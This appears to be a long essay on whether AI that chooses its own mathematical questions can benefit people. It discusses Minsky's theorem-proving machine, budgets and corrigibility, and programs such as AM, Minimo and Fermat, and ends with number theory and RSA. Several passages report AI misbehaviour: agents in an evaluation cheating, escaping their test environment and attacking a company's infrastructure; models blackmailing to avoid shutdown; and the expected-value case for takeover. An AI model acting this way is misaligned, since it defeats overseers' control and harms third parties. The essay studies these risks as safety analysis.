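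In January 2025, Timothy Gowers's main argument against worrying about extinction was that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill everybody. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, now counts his arguments from that time among those that make people who have studied the subject roll their eyes. Minsky's machine does not need wants, because it only has to rank plans and carry out the best one. A route planner already ranks roads by travel time without wanting anything.

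A better objection is that the convergence may be weaker than Bostrom supposed. The philosopher Gallow used decision theory to work out what an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. He found some bias towards preserving its desires, leaving less to chance and keeping more options open, but no general bias towards acquiring resources. This weakens predictions about an AI whose goals are completely unknown. It does much less to weaken predictions about Minsky's machine, because its goal is known and computing power obviously serves that goal.

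There is now some evidence from real systems too. In August 2026 researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated an incident in which more than 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation had tasks that, by mistake, had no legitimate solution. The agents set up a message board to coordinate cheating. Hundreds of them broke out of their test environment and attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said that they also worked hard to get better internet access, apparently because it might be useful and not because a particular plan to cheat required it. Their actions fell far short of taking over the Earth, but their original goal was only to pass a test.

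### What the last fraction of certainty is worth

The fourth assumption is less odd than it may look, because even a proof can leave some doubt. The machine's proof assistant could have a bug, its hardware could have failed during the check, or the formal statement could differ slightly from the Riemann hypothesis. People accept such doubts once they are small enough. When the real proof appeared in November 2026, independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on it (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*), but they did not go on to rebuild the computers to rule out hardware faults.

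Suppose the machine scores 1 if the answer it records is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its expected score is then simply the probability that the answer is right. It has a proof and is 99.9% sure of it. By building new hardware and repeating every check, it could become 99.99% sure. The gain is

0.9999 − 0.999 = 0.0009.

The calculation subtracts nothing for the resources used, so the machine should continue whether the new hardware is one laptop or covers a continent. The next step, from 0.9999 to 0.99999, gains another 0.00009. Each gain is a tenth of the one before but never zero, so the machine always gains more by continuing than by stopping.

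The machine's calculation does, however, include the chance that a takeover fails. Let q be the probability that it succeeds. If people respond to a failed attempt by destroying the machine and its answer, the attempt has an expected score of q × 0.9999. This is higher than the 0.999 the machine can get by not trying only if q is above about 0.9991, so the machine would behave well unless it was almost certain to succeed. But if people would keep the recorded answer after stopping the machine, the expected score of an attempt is 0.999 + 0.0009q, and any chance of success makes it worthwhile. Good behaviour by a weak machine is therefore poor evidence of how the same machine would behave with more power.

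The machine stops sooner if it has to weigh the cost of computing. Suppose a right answer is worth $1 million, the size of the prize for the Riemann hypothesis, and each tenfold reduction in doubt costs $200 in computing. Raising the probability of being right from 0.999 to 0.9999 is worth 0.0009 × $1 million = $900, so the machine pays for it. The next step is worth only $90, so the machine stops at 0.9999, having spent $200. If it instead had a fixed budget of $500 and didn't weigh the cost, it would take both steps and stop with $100 left. The second step would waste money, but it wouldn't be a catastrophe.

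### Budgets, thresholds and machines that only answer

As these sums suggest, the problem is easy to fix for a machine that cannot evade its limits. It is harder for a machine that can, because the designer has to specify everything the formula should penalize. If the formula penalizes only the use of rented computers, the machine can use stolen ones without penalty. It can also sacrifice human lives without penalty, unless somebody remembered to include them. A designer who wants a complete penalty term has to assign a weight to everything people care about, which is much harder than stating the Riemann hypothesis.

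A budget avoids the pricing, but it has to cover everything done on the machine's behalf. Omohundro notes that a system can copy itself or create other agents to promote its goals, and their computing might not be counted against its budget. If operators enforce the budget from outside, the machine gains by getting round it. The agents in the OpenAI evaluation had limits of this kind.

Another remedy is to tell the machine to stop once it is, say, 99.9% sure. This removes the endless rechecking but has no effect until the machine reaches the threshold. Before November 2026 nobody knew how much work a proof would take, or whether one existed, and a machine stuck at 99% would have had as much use for extra computers as one with no threshold. A threshold also doesn't restrict the means. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers a machine that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success.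 The first such plan it finds might be the one that maximises the chance of success, which includes a takeover.

Some people would instead build a system that only answers questions. If it performs a fixed calculation, prints the result and has no control over how much computing it gets, most of the story no longer applies. A system that chooses its answers for their effects is less safe, because it could answer that it needs a bigger computer. The larger problem is that people want more than answers. In August 2026 a staff member at Anthropic asked an unreleased version of its model Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. The model coordinated about 60 subagents, ran 2,400 shell commands and downloaded 54 papers to check that its result was new, which a system that only answers questions could not have done.

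Stuart Russell has proposed leaving the machine uncertain about its goal. In his example, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. If its goal is instead whatever the person really wants, and it isn't sure what that is, an attempt to switch it off gives it useful information about that goal, so it has a reason to allow the attempt. This deals with harms left out of the machine's goal better than adding a longer list of penalties would. However, it depends on the machine staying uncertain. A machine that became wrongly convinced that people wanted certainty about the Riemann hypothesis regardless of the harm would pose the same danger as Minsky's.

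### Goals that nobody set

Someone in the story asked about the Riemann hypothesis without asking for a takeover. The phrase "a goal no person set" can cover at least four situations, which carry different dangers.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people may specify a machine's goal badly. If they cannot interfere with the machine once they have started it, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He compared such machines with magic in stories like "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. Wiener thought speed was part of the danger, because people may not understand what a machine is doing until it has finished.

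A system may also learn the wrong goal in training. Suppose developers reward a theorem prover whenever a proof assistant accepts its work. They hope it will learn to prove theorems, but the reward is only a proxy for that. The system may instead learn to get its work accepted by any route, including exploiting a bug in the checker or a definition that makes the theorem trivial. Although the developers chose the reward, no one intended the system to learn that goal.

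Instrumental goals can arise without anybody's choice even when the final goal is exactly what a person intended. Acquiring computers is an example.

Minsky's machine is given its question, whereas in AI-directed mathematics the system chooses its own. The machine's danger comes from a badly specified goal and the instrumental goals that follow from it, so the story doesn't support the claim that research benefits people only if somebody's purposes guide the choice of questions. It does show that having a person choose the question isn't enough to ensure a benefit, and that research can have worse outcomes than being useless. A machine with the goal of classifying every n-cohesive ring would have the same reason to seize the Earth's computers, but one that chose its own questions and stayed within a fixed allowance of computing would at worst waste that allowance. Throwing away the theorems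 would be an adequate response only to the limited machine.

### Whether intelligence would improve the goal

Under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a machine clever enough to take over the world could have only one goal, to prove a theorem. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He can easily conceive of an AI whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and he thinks it would be easier to build than one with human-like values.

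One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover that killing people for a theorem is wrong and would therefore not do it. David Hume held that beliefs never motivate anyone without some desire. If he was right, the machine could know that its plan was wrong and carry on. Bostrom does not rely on Hume, however. Even if moral beliefs can motivate, a strong enough desire for something else could override them, or a machine could be extremely good at planning without ever acquiring moral beliefs.

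Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made a more serious objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022). They argued that the thesis is plausible for narrow intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. But a machine that could outwit all of humanity would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on its ends. On their view, the argument for catastrophe is inconsistent because it assumes general intelligence to explain the machine's power but only narrow intelligence to explain why it keeps a stupid goal.

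The best reply is that being able to reflect on a goal is not a reason to give it up. The machine would evaluate any proposed new goal by its present one, and by that standard, giving up on the Riemann hypothesis would be a mistake. Similarly, a pacifist would refuse a pill that would make them want to kill, even though they could understand the state of mind it would produce. This reply shows that Minsky's machine is possible, but not that anyone is likely to build it. Bostrom himself says that the orthogonality thesis concerns what is logically possible, not how easy it would be to give a machine a particular goal. Today's language models acquire much of their behaviour, as well as their abilities, from human writing, which is full of people who care about more than one thing. Only experiment can settle whether these models end up with the purposes their developers intended.

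### Whether intended purposes carry over from training

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on this at Anthropic. Earlier tests had put AI models in fictional dilemmas, some of which gave them a reason to protect themselves. In one, a model with the goal of serving American interests learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models chose blackmail, and their reasoning, that being shut down would end their ability to pursue the goal, was nearly identical to Bostrom's argument about survival.

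Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing temptations very similar to those in the test, the obvious remedy, reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers rewrote the examples so that the AI also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set brought it to about 1%. They then tried examples less like the test, in which a person faced the dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. These worked as well as the larger set with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour.

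The test result was therefore a poor guide to what the model had learned. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on imitations of the test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Similarly, if a prover were trained to stay within its computing budget on thousands of school problems and always did, it would be a mistake to assume it would do the same on the Riemann hypothesis.

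Kutasov and colleagues tested a limited set of scenarios, and they do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They also write that aligning superintelligent AI is still an unsolved problem, and that their audits cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own. They found methods that carry over to new situations better than the obvious one does, but did not show that any method carries over to all of them. The experiments also come from one company and concern only its own models. Even so, they are a good reason not to assume that a system has the goal its developers meant to give it, especially when its work takes it far from anything in its training.

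### Why the actual proof does not test the argument

An AI has now helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis without destroying the Earth, but we can learn very little from this about Minsky's argument, which concerns a machine with an unlimited goal and the power to pursue it against everyone's wishes. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, obtained the proof through what *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) describes as "judicious and patient prompting" of an unreleased model. He worked alongside the model, which had no standing instruction to remove every last doubt.

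The failed attempt in August differed from Minsky's scenario, in which the machine would have needed no encouragement and would not have stopped at a partial result. The attempt took two sessions, in which the model produced 31 million tokens (short pieces of text). After the model had tried 650 ideas without success, the staff member, who was not a mathematician, asked it to try again. For the next day and a half he mostly sent messages such as "keep going", which seem to have helped the model past its initial doubt that it could make progress. It ended with a partial result and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

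A safe outcome was to be expected in these conditions, whether or not Minsky was right about the others. The proof does affect the assumption about power. Days before the announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a solution around 2035. Häggström takes the surprise as a warning that AI may soon be able to do the research needed to improve itself, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky making a similar argument. Both inferences are uncertain because skill at proving theorems may not transfer fully to AI research. But anyone who dismissed Minsky's story because they thought no machine would be capable enough now has less reason to do so.

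## Programs that choose their own mathematics: AM, Minimo and Fermat

Programs have chosen some of their own mathematical questions since the 1970s. They are far weaker than the machines in the two thought experiments, but their designers have published how they work. Readers can therefore see what makes a program put one question ahead of another and where that preference came from.

### AM and its rules of thumb

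Douglas Lenat's doctoral thesis at Stanford University, *AM* (1976), described a program of the same name that began with 115 simple concepts from set theory, such as union and equality. Lenat gave it no information about numbers or proofs. Each concept was like a form with about 25 blanks, such as its definition, examples, generalisations and worth, most of them empty at first. AM worked entirely by choosing a blank and trying to fill it in, which sometimes produced a new concept with blanks of its own.

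Lenat gave AM about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, to help it choose. According to one, if ten times as many things fail a test as pass it, a weaker version of the test may be more interesting. Another was to look at the inverse of any interesting function. Whenever a heuristic suggested a task, AM added it to an agenda with the reasons for doing it and a numerical priority. The priority could rise if another heuristic suggested the same task for a different reason. AM carried out the task at the top of the agenda, then took the next one.

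This procedure led AM to the numbers. It looked for examples of equality and found so few that it weakened the definition. Two lists are equal if their first items match and the rest of the lists are equal too. AM dropped the condition on the first items, so lists only had to have the same length. Another rule then replaced every item in a list with the same token, T, so that any list of three things became T, T, T. These rows of Ts behave like the counting numbers. But as Haase (1987) points out in *Discovery Systems*, Lenat himself named the concept "Numbers" and so connected it with the mathematics people already knew.

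From there AM moved into elementary number theory. It arrived at multiplication in four ways and rated it highly because they agreed. It then turned to factoring, the inverse of multiplication. One of its heuristics was to look for inputs that give a function extreme values, and this led it to the primes, the numbers that factor in the fewest ways. AM then restricted addition to primes and conjectured that the sums cover the even numbers, which is Goldbach's conjecture, and that every number factors into primes in only one way. In a couple of hours it defined about 300 new concepts, roughly half of them well known to mathematicians.

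Lenat had not asked for any of these in particular. He had looked for a field whose activities "had no specific goal", and the only aim he gave AM was to keep working on highly rated tasks. He wrote that it would have been acceptable if AM had stayed in set theory and never found numbers. This makes the program hard to judge. *Evaluating AM* raises the question of whether to judge it by its results, the quality of the route to them, or how far it got from its starting point.

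Mathematics gained little from AM's work on numbers with unusually many factors, but Lenat learned something from it. The heuristic about extremes picks out these numbers as well as the primes. For example, 12 has six divisors, more than any smaller number. AM found a regularity in the prime factors of such numbers, and Lenat worked out a small theory of them himself. He later learned that Srinivasa Ramanujan had proposed the same definition in 1915, although their results only partly overlapped. Lenat's experience fits the counter-view that people can learn from questions they did not ask, but he was unusually well placed to do so because he had written the heuristics and was watching the output.

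### Why AM ran dry

AM's results got worse as it moved away from its starting concepts. It defined exponentiation as repeated multiplication, found no obvious properties and dropped it. It never mastered remainders or greatest common divisors, and without these it could not get much further in number theory. Lenat blamed the heuristics, which he called "compiled hindsight". People learn what is worth trying with prime numbers by working with them, but AM had to keep using the rules it started with.

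The obvious remedy was to let the program discover new heuristics the way it discovered concepts. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, which also covers Lenat's next program, Eurisko, Lenat and Brown report that this was much harder than it had seemed. The difficulty helped them see why AM had worked. AM wrote its definitions as short programs in LISP, a programming language with mathematical foundations, so a small change to one definition often produced another meaningful one. For instance, dropping a condition from the definition of equality gave equality of length. The heuristics were long pieces of code, and small changes to them rarely produced anything useful. If this explanation is right, AM got some human mathematical taste from its programming language.

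Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in an article also called *AM*, used the program as an example of a general fault in AI research, which relied on impressive programs without always stating the theory behind them. They found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure", and the differing accounts of its most famous discovery, the prime numbers, seem to support this. In his opening chapter, Lenat attributes the discovery to the heuristic about extremes. Haase, who partly rebuilt AM, attributes it to a different heuristic, which AM applied after finding that some factorisations are pairs.

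It matters which heuristics led AM to concepts such as primes, because Lenat already knew about primes when he wrote them. If some heuristics in effect directed AM to famous concepts, its arrival at those concepts is little evidence of what it would find elsewhere. Lenat reported that AM kept working when he upset its settings in various ways, and that it was almost as productive when he added concepts from plane geometry. These experiments make accidental fine-tuning less likely, but Lenat knew plane geometry too, so they don't rule out that his heuristics steered AM toward concepts he already knew.

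### Minimo and problems that are hard but provable

A program without a long list of such rules needs some other reason to prefer one statement to another. Chess programs don't have this difficulty, because the rules of chess determine who has won. The rules of logic determine whether a proof is correct, but not which statements to prove. In such situations, machine learning researchers use intrinsic motivation, in which a program gets its reward from its own activity, such as reaching a difficult goal it set for itself.

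Poesia, Broman and colleagues applied this idea to mathematics in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024). Their program, Minimo, starts with the axioms of a subject and an untrained language model. The model both proposes conjectures and guides the search for proofs. Minimo tries to propose conjectures that it can prove, but only with difficulty.

A model with random weights would normally produce gibberish, so at each step Minimo lets it choose only symbols that could continue a well-formed statement. After "2 + 1 =", for example, it can choose a number but not another equals sign. Every finished conjecture is therefore meaningful, although it may well be false.

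Minimo measures a theorem's difficulty by how likely its own model is to write the proof. The probability of a proof is the product of the probabilities the model gives to its steps. A four-step proof has a probability of 1/16 if the model gives each step 1/2, but 1/10,000 if it gives each step 1/10, so the theorem counts as harder in the second case. After each round, Minimo labels the least likely 10% of the proofs hard and the most likely 50% trivial, with the rest in between. It trains the model on the labelled statements, then prompts it for more hard ones. Since the model also trains on the proofs, theorems that were hard in one round tend to become easy in the next, so the conjectures have to keep getting harder.

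In the first rounds, Minimo proves only about 10 to 20% of its conjectures, which would leave it little to learn from, so it also learns from its failures by relabelling them. For example, while trying and failing to prove that 2 + 1 = 0, it may apply the axioms in a way that proves 2 + 1 = 3. Minimo then treats the search as a successful attempt to prove 2 + 1 = 3, removes the irrelevant steps and trains on the rest. It can collect hundreds of true statements this way. When Poesia and colleagues turned relabelling off, the program drifted into proposing only easy conjectures.

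Minimo ran separately on propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory, for five rounds of 200 conjectures each. In all three subjects, the conjectures it proved became harder, measured against any earlier version of the model, and later versions were better at proving new conjectures. In group theory, the average length of its proofs of its own conjectures grew from 2.67 steps to 5, and the longest proof grew from 4 steps to 9.

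Poesia and colleagues also tested Minimo on theorems that people had chosen: 35 theorems of propositional logic from a 1952 textbook by Stephen Kleene, and ten levels of the Natural Number Game, which teaches beginners to use Lean. Minimo had trained on neither, but its success rate on both rose as it practised on its own problems. It proved four of Kleene's theorems only after the last round of practice. In arithmetic, only the final version could prove that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1 for all n and m, which requires induction on m, not n.

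The test was small, and the researchers had to pick theorems with proofs that start directly from the axioms, because Minimo cannot save a result and use it again. Even so, a program that chose its own questions became better at answering people's. The questions themselves were no use to anybody. In group theory, the conjecture with the longest proof says that for every g,

if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))).

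Here e is the identity element, which leaves anything multiplied by it unchanged. The left side of the second equation is therefore e, and the right side is (g⁻¹)², which is also e by assumption. The theorem reduces to e = e, with enough unnecessary terms to make the proof nine steps long. Difficulty is easy to measure, but it is a poor measure of interestingness because a program can increase it by making statements longer. The trained prover was the part of this run that people could use.

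### A definition of a useful theorem

Mathematicians avoid very long proofs by building on earlier theorems. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (Ota, Osa and Harada, 2026) describes a program that does the same, saving some of its theorems in a library and using them in later proofs. It cannot keep every theorem, so the researchers had to define what makes one useful.

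The program works in propositional logic, which concerns how statements combine through words like "if" and "not". With → for "if … then" and ¬ for "not", its axioms are:

1. A → (B → A)
2. (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))
3. (¬A → ¬B) → (B → A)

The letters can stand for any statements. The only other rule derives Y from X and X → Y. In each attempt the program takes at most seven steps, each introducing an axiom or applying the rule. Like Minimo, it learns from any theorem it reaches, whether or not that was the target.

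Ota and colleagues call a theorem useful if it is general and the program finds it hard to prove again. To count as general, it must not be a special case of another candidate. For example, (A → B) → (A → B) is just A → A with "A → B" in place of A, so the program discards it. For each remaining theorem, it estimates the chance of proving it again as

(m + 1) / (n + 2),

where n is the number of attempts so far and m is the number of successes. It keeps the theorems with the lowest estimates. Ten failures in ten attempts give 1/12, while a single failure in a single attempt gives 1/3, so one unlucky attempt isn't enough to make a theorem look hard. The idea is that storing a theorem saves the most work when the program cannot easily find it again.

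Over six generations the program found tens of thousands of theorems and stored 38, fewer than one in 500. The researchers compared its discoveries with 30 problems they had kept out of its training, all from Kleene's textbook. It had proved 30% of them. OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 solved about 23% in the same system with one attempt at each. GPT-5 solved more when the researchers put the 38 stored theorems in its prompt.

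One of the problems that GPT-5 could solve only with this help was A → (¬A → B), which says that a statement and its negation together imply anything. Two of the stored theorems were enough:

T1: ¬A → (A → B)

T2: (A → (B → C)) → (D → ((A → B) → (A → C)))

T1 is a well-known principle of logic. T2 is the second axiom with an extra condition, D, that does nothing, and it would look out of place in a textbook. But together they give a short proof. In T2, put ¬A for A, A for B, B for C, and A for D. The first part of T2 is then T1, so what follows it is also a theorem:

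A → ((¬A → A) → (¬A → B)).

The second axiom turns this into

(A → (¬A → A)) → (A → (¬A → B)).

The part in the first brackets is an instance of the first axiom, so the rest, which is the statement to prove, follows.

Ota and colleagues mention an earlier system whose designers asked a language model whether the system's theorems looked useful. T2 suggests that such appearances can mislead, and that it is better to test whether a theorem helps somebody prove something. By that standard, results that no person had requested turned out to be useful, but the user was another machine, and nobody was waiting for the answers. Anyone can settle a statement in propositional logic by checking every combination of true and false for its letters, although this takes a very long time when there are many letters. The researchers have not yet tried the method in a subject without such a check.

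### Fermat and the search for a measure of interest

Neither Minimo nor the library-building program invents concepts as AM did. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) returned to concept invention with newer methods in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*. Their software environment, Fermat, starts with a few concepts and a fixed set of actions. Nine kinds of action create definitions, four create conjectures, and others try to prove or disprove a conjecture. In number theory, these last actions send the conjecture to an automatic prover called Z3.

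It takes only four actions to get from multiplication to the primes. The first turns the relation "x times z equals y" into "x divides y" by requiring only that some such z exists. The second counts the divisors of a given y. The third specialises "a equals b" to "a equals 2". The fourth combines the last two results into "the number of divisors of y equals 2", which is true exactly when y is prime. But thousands of other combinations are possible at every stage, and nearly all of them lead to something dull.

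In Fermat, an interestingness measure is a short computer program that takes a concept and the theory so far and returns a score. Fermat develops the highest-scoring concepts further. Simon Colton, Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh had written several such measures by hand for HR, a program they described in 2000. Their comprehensibility measure is 1 divided by the number of steps in a concept's construction, so the primes in the example above would score 1/4. Their applicability measure is the share of known cases that satisfy the definition.

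Tsoukalas and colleagues wanted the measures to improve without anyone rewriting them. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, writes variations on existing measures. Each new measure guides several runs of Fermat, and the measures with the best runs become the examples for the next round. The full method, EvoAbstract, also extracts useful code from good measures and stores it for reuse. A simpler method, FunSearch, does the same without storing code.

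But this requires a standard for a good run. The researchers took 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from a number theory book based on the training of the American olympiad team, and made a similar list of 67 items for a finite field, a number system with only 27 elements. A run earns one point for each listed item it finds and nothing for anything else. The measure provides intrinsic motivation during a run, but the researchers use the scores from these lists to select which measures to keep.

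The table gives the average number of listed items found per one-minute run. For the two evolutionary methods, it uses the best measure from each of four separate searches.

| What guided the run | Numbers, starting from zero and "next number" | Numbers, starting with arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| Comprehensibility, from HR | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
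| GPT-4o's measures, average of 64 | 5.26 | 6.46 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o's best measure | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

Selection clearly helped, but storing pieces of code may not have. EvoAbstract came out ahead in only one column, and its results there varied so much that the difference could easily be chance. It often improved faster at first, then got stuck on patterns it had already stored.

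The rows for GPT-4o are the most informative about taste. This model was trained on a great deal of mathematics, yet the average measure it wrote was only slightly better than random choice, and a rule from 2000 that prefers short constructions roughly matched or beat its best one. Its measures often gave high scores to irrelevant early concepts, each of which led the search further astray. Newer models might well do better, but in this experiment, what a model had learned from texts was of little use until the researchers tested it against a list of things people care about.

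Even with the best measure, Fermat found only about 13% of the number theory list. It rediscovered divisibility, powers and primes, but had trouble finding the listed conjectures. The best measures overrated equality, which produced many redundant or empty statements. By the time a run reached the primes, it had usually built up so many other concepts that it rarely did anything worthwhile with the primes. A run also gets no point for a new concept, however important, because everything on the list is already in a book, and a faster computer would not change that. This selects measures that are good at finding what people found interesting in the past, and one can only hope that they also work for mathematics nobody has seen.

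### What a machine should report back

A program that went beyond the known lists would have to decide which of its results to show people. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) compares such a program to an unmanned vehicle on a new planet. The vehicle cannot send back everything, so its designers have to consider what they would regret missing.

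They use a deliberately silly example to show how much there would be to leave out. In it, a program starts with ten true statements and at each step joins every pair of its latest statements with "and". Ignoring small factors, it has 10² statements after one step, 10⁴ after two and 10⁸ after three. After five steps it has 10³² true statements, none worth reporting.

One solution would be a measure that depends only on how statements and proofs connect to one another. For example, a theorem might deserve a report if it shortens many other proofs, much as in the proof-shortening test. Barkeshli and colleagues ask whether conditions of this sort could pick out human mathematics from everything provable, without reference to what the statements mean to people. They do not assume that the answer is yes, and think mathematics may resemble the history of life, in which natural selection explains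 a lot but accidents have also decided a lot. The answer matters for the objection because a machine could work out what people would want to know without being told anything about them if structure were enough, but somebody would have to tell it if accidents played a large part.

The library of 38 theorems gives a little evidence on both sides. Its two criteria, generality and difficulty, don't refer to people, yet they led the program to T1, which logicians have known for centuries, and to a standard rule for chaining implications together. They also led it to T2 and to longer formulas that no logician would think to name.

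Barkeshli and colleagues list ten criteria for a program that makes discoveries on its own. For instance, it should propose new definitions as well as theorems, select a small number of its results as discoveries, and give reasons for the selection. It should also be able to add its discoveries to its starting knowledge and keep finding new ones without limit. AM fails this last requirement because it eventually stopped making new discoveries, and Fermat gets stuck among the many concepts it generates. Minimo does not propose definitions. Another criterion is independent checks on the choice of discoveries, including evaluation by people.

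Yang-Hui He (2025), in *Mathematics*, describes a shorter test, named after the number theorist Bryan Birch. A discovery passes the Birch Test if it is automatic, interpretable and non-trivial. It is automatic if no person intervened in choosing the data, the literature or the algorithm. It is interpretable if the statement makes sense to a human expert, which rules out a neural network that predicts the right numbers for reasons nobody understands. It is non-trivial if it matters to the scientific community.

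In November 2025, He thought nothing had passed the test. He named three results that had come close: a formula about knots, a pattern in number theory called murmurations, and solutions of the fluid flow equations that break down in an unstable way. Most of the programs above fall short too. Lenat wrote AM's heuristics, so its discovery of primes was not automatic in He's sense. Minimo's padded theorem is interpretable but trivial. The automation test is so strict that a sceptic might say nothing could ever pass it, since somebody has to write the first program.

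The first requirement excludes people from the search, but the other two require people to judge its results. A machine could therefore pass the Birch Test only if it produced, without human direction, something that experts understood and cared about. If the objection's second premise were true, and results could serve people only when somebody's purposes had guided the choice of questions, no machine would ever pass. For the near future, He expects people and AI to do mathematics together. Even if machines took over completely in the distant future, he thinks mathematicians would still be valuable as "priests to oracles", who interpret the results for everyone else.

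### Whose taste the programs used

The rough test for the third degree of direction is also useful here. It is whether a program's questions would have changed if its designers had wanted something else from mathematics, and AM's certainly would have. Its heuristics not only ranked tasks but also suggested every task it considered, so removing a heuristic left AM with fewer tasks to consider. AM used Lenat's taste, along with whatever earlier mathematicians had contributed through LISP.

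The texts that GPT-4o-mini learned from had some influence on Fermat's evolved measures, but the lists determined which measures were selected. With a list from a geometry book and matching starting concepts, the same method would have favoured different measures. In number theory, the selection largely reflected the taste of the people who wrote the olympiad book. They had chosen their material to train contestants and probably never expected it to guide a machine.

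Taste learned from texts can do better than GPT-4o's measures did, at least outside mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* describes an experiment in which the physicist Mario Krenn trained an AI on millions of research papers and had it suggest personalised research ideas to more than 100 scientists. They gave most of the ideas the lowest mark, but rated about a quarter interesting or very interesting. If a quarter of a machine's theorems were useful, they would be worth going through unless each took very long to judge. However, the scientists judged only whether the ideas were interesting, and nobody had to spend a year finding out whether they were right.

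Minimo depends least on anyone's taste. Its designers chose the axioms and told it to look for hard problems, but that goal doesn't favor any particular mathematics. It would have proposed the same conjectures if they had cared only about results with practical uses. The library-building program is similar, although it selects for general theorems, which most mathematicians also prefer. Both programs still produced something that helped with problems people had written, which counts against the objection's second premise.

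They did so in very favourable conditions, though. Kleene's theorems are among the first things anyone would prove from those axioms, and a program that explores in every direction will find many of the results near its starting point. Unguided search is much less likely to reach a particular theorem hundreds of steps away, because the number of possible paths grows so quickly. Even with its designer's taste to guide the search, AM stopped making useful progress after a few hours.

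## Number theory before it had practical uses

People studied mathematical questions with no use in mind long before programs did, and some of their answers later became very useful. This history is the best support for the counter-view. The most popular example is number theory, the study of whole numbers, which mathematicians pursued for over two thousand years before anyone used it to keep messages secret.

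The Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy defended his subject as an art in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940). He counted knowledge as useful if it was likely to add to people's material comfort, now or fairly soon. By that standard he thought school mathematics useful, and the mathematics of Fermat, Euler and Gauss almost entirely useless. Writing early in the Second World War, he found some consolation in that uselessness. Science does harm as well as good, and he hoped that number theory's distance from ordinary life would keep it "gentle and clean". He knew of no use for it in war and thought it very unlikely that anyone would find one for many years.

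Hardy cared which theorems he proved. He thought that facts such as 8712 = 4 × 2178 and 9801 = 9 × 1089, in which a number is a multiple of its own digits reversed, belonged in puzzle columns. A serious theorem also needed generality and depth. He distinguished depth from difficulty, because a superficial theorem can be very hard to prove. Minimo looks for difficulty and has no way to distinguish it from depth.

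### Encryption with two prime numbers

Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to agree on a secret key, typically by sending a courier. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed that everyone have two keys, a public one for locking messages and a private one for unlocking them, but they had no practical way to do it. The following year Rivest, Shamir and Adleman found one in number theory, which they described in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*. They expected electronic mail to replace paper mail and wanted it to be private. Their method is now called RSA, after their initials.

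It works even with tiny numbers. Suppose Alice wants to receive secret messages:

1. She picks two primes, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33.
2. She calculates (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20.
3. She looks for two numbers whose product leaves remainder 1 after division by 20, and chooses 3 and 7, since 3 × 7 = 21.
4. She publishes 33 and 3. She keeps 7 secret, along with her two primes.

Bob wants to send her the number 4. He cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. Alice raises 31 to the seventh power and takes the remainder after division by 33. She can keep the numbers small by taking remainders as she goes. 31² is 961, which leaves a remainder of 4, so 31⁴ leaves 4 × 4 = 16. 31⁶ leaves the same remainder as 16 × 4 = 64, which is 31. 31⁷ leaves the same remainder as 31 × 31, which is 4, the number Bob wanted to send.

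Cubing 4 and then taking the seventh power gives 4²¹. The number 20 from the second step is the number of units in Z/33, the ring of remainders after division by 33. In the eighteenth century Euler proved that any unit, raised to the power of the number of units, leaves remainder 1. Therefore 4²⁰ leaves remainder 1, and 4²¹ leaves 4. Euler was extending a theorem that Fermat had stated in 1640 while studying perfect numbers. These numbers, such as 6, equal the sum of their smaller divisors and had no evident practical use.

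Alice can also sign a message by using her secret key first. She raises 4 to the seventh power, which leaves a remainder of 16, and publishes both 4 and 16. Anyone can cube 16, get 4 back and conclude that the signature came from someone who knew the secret key, 7.

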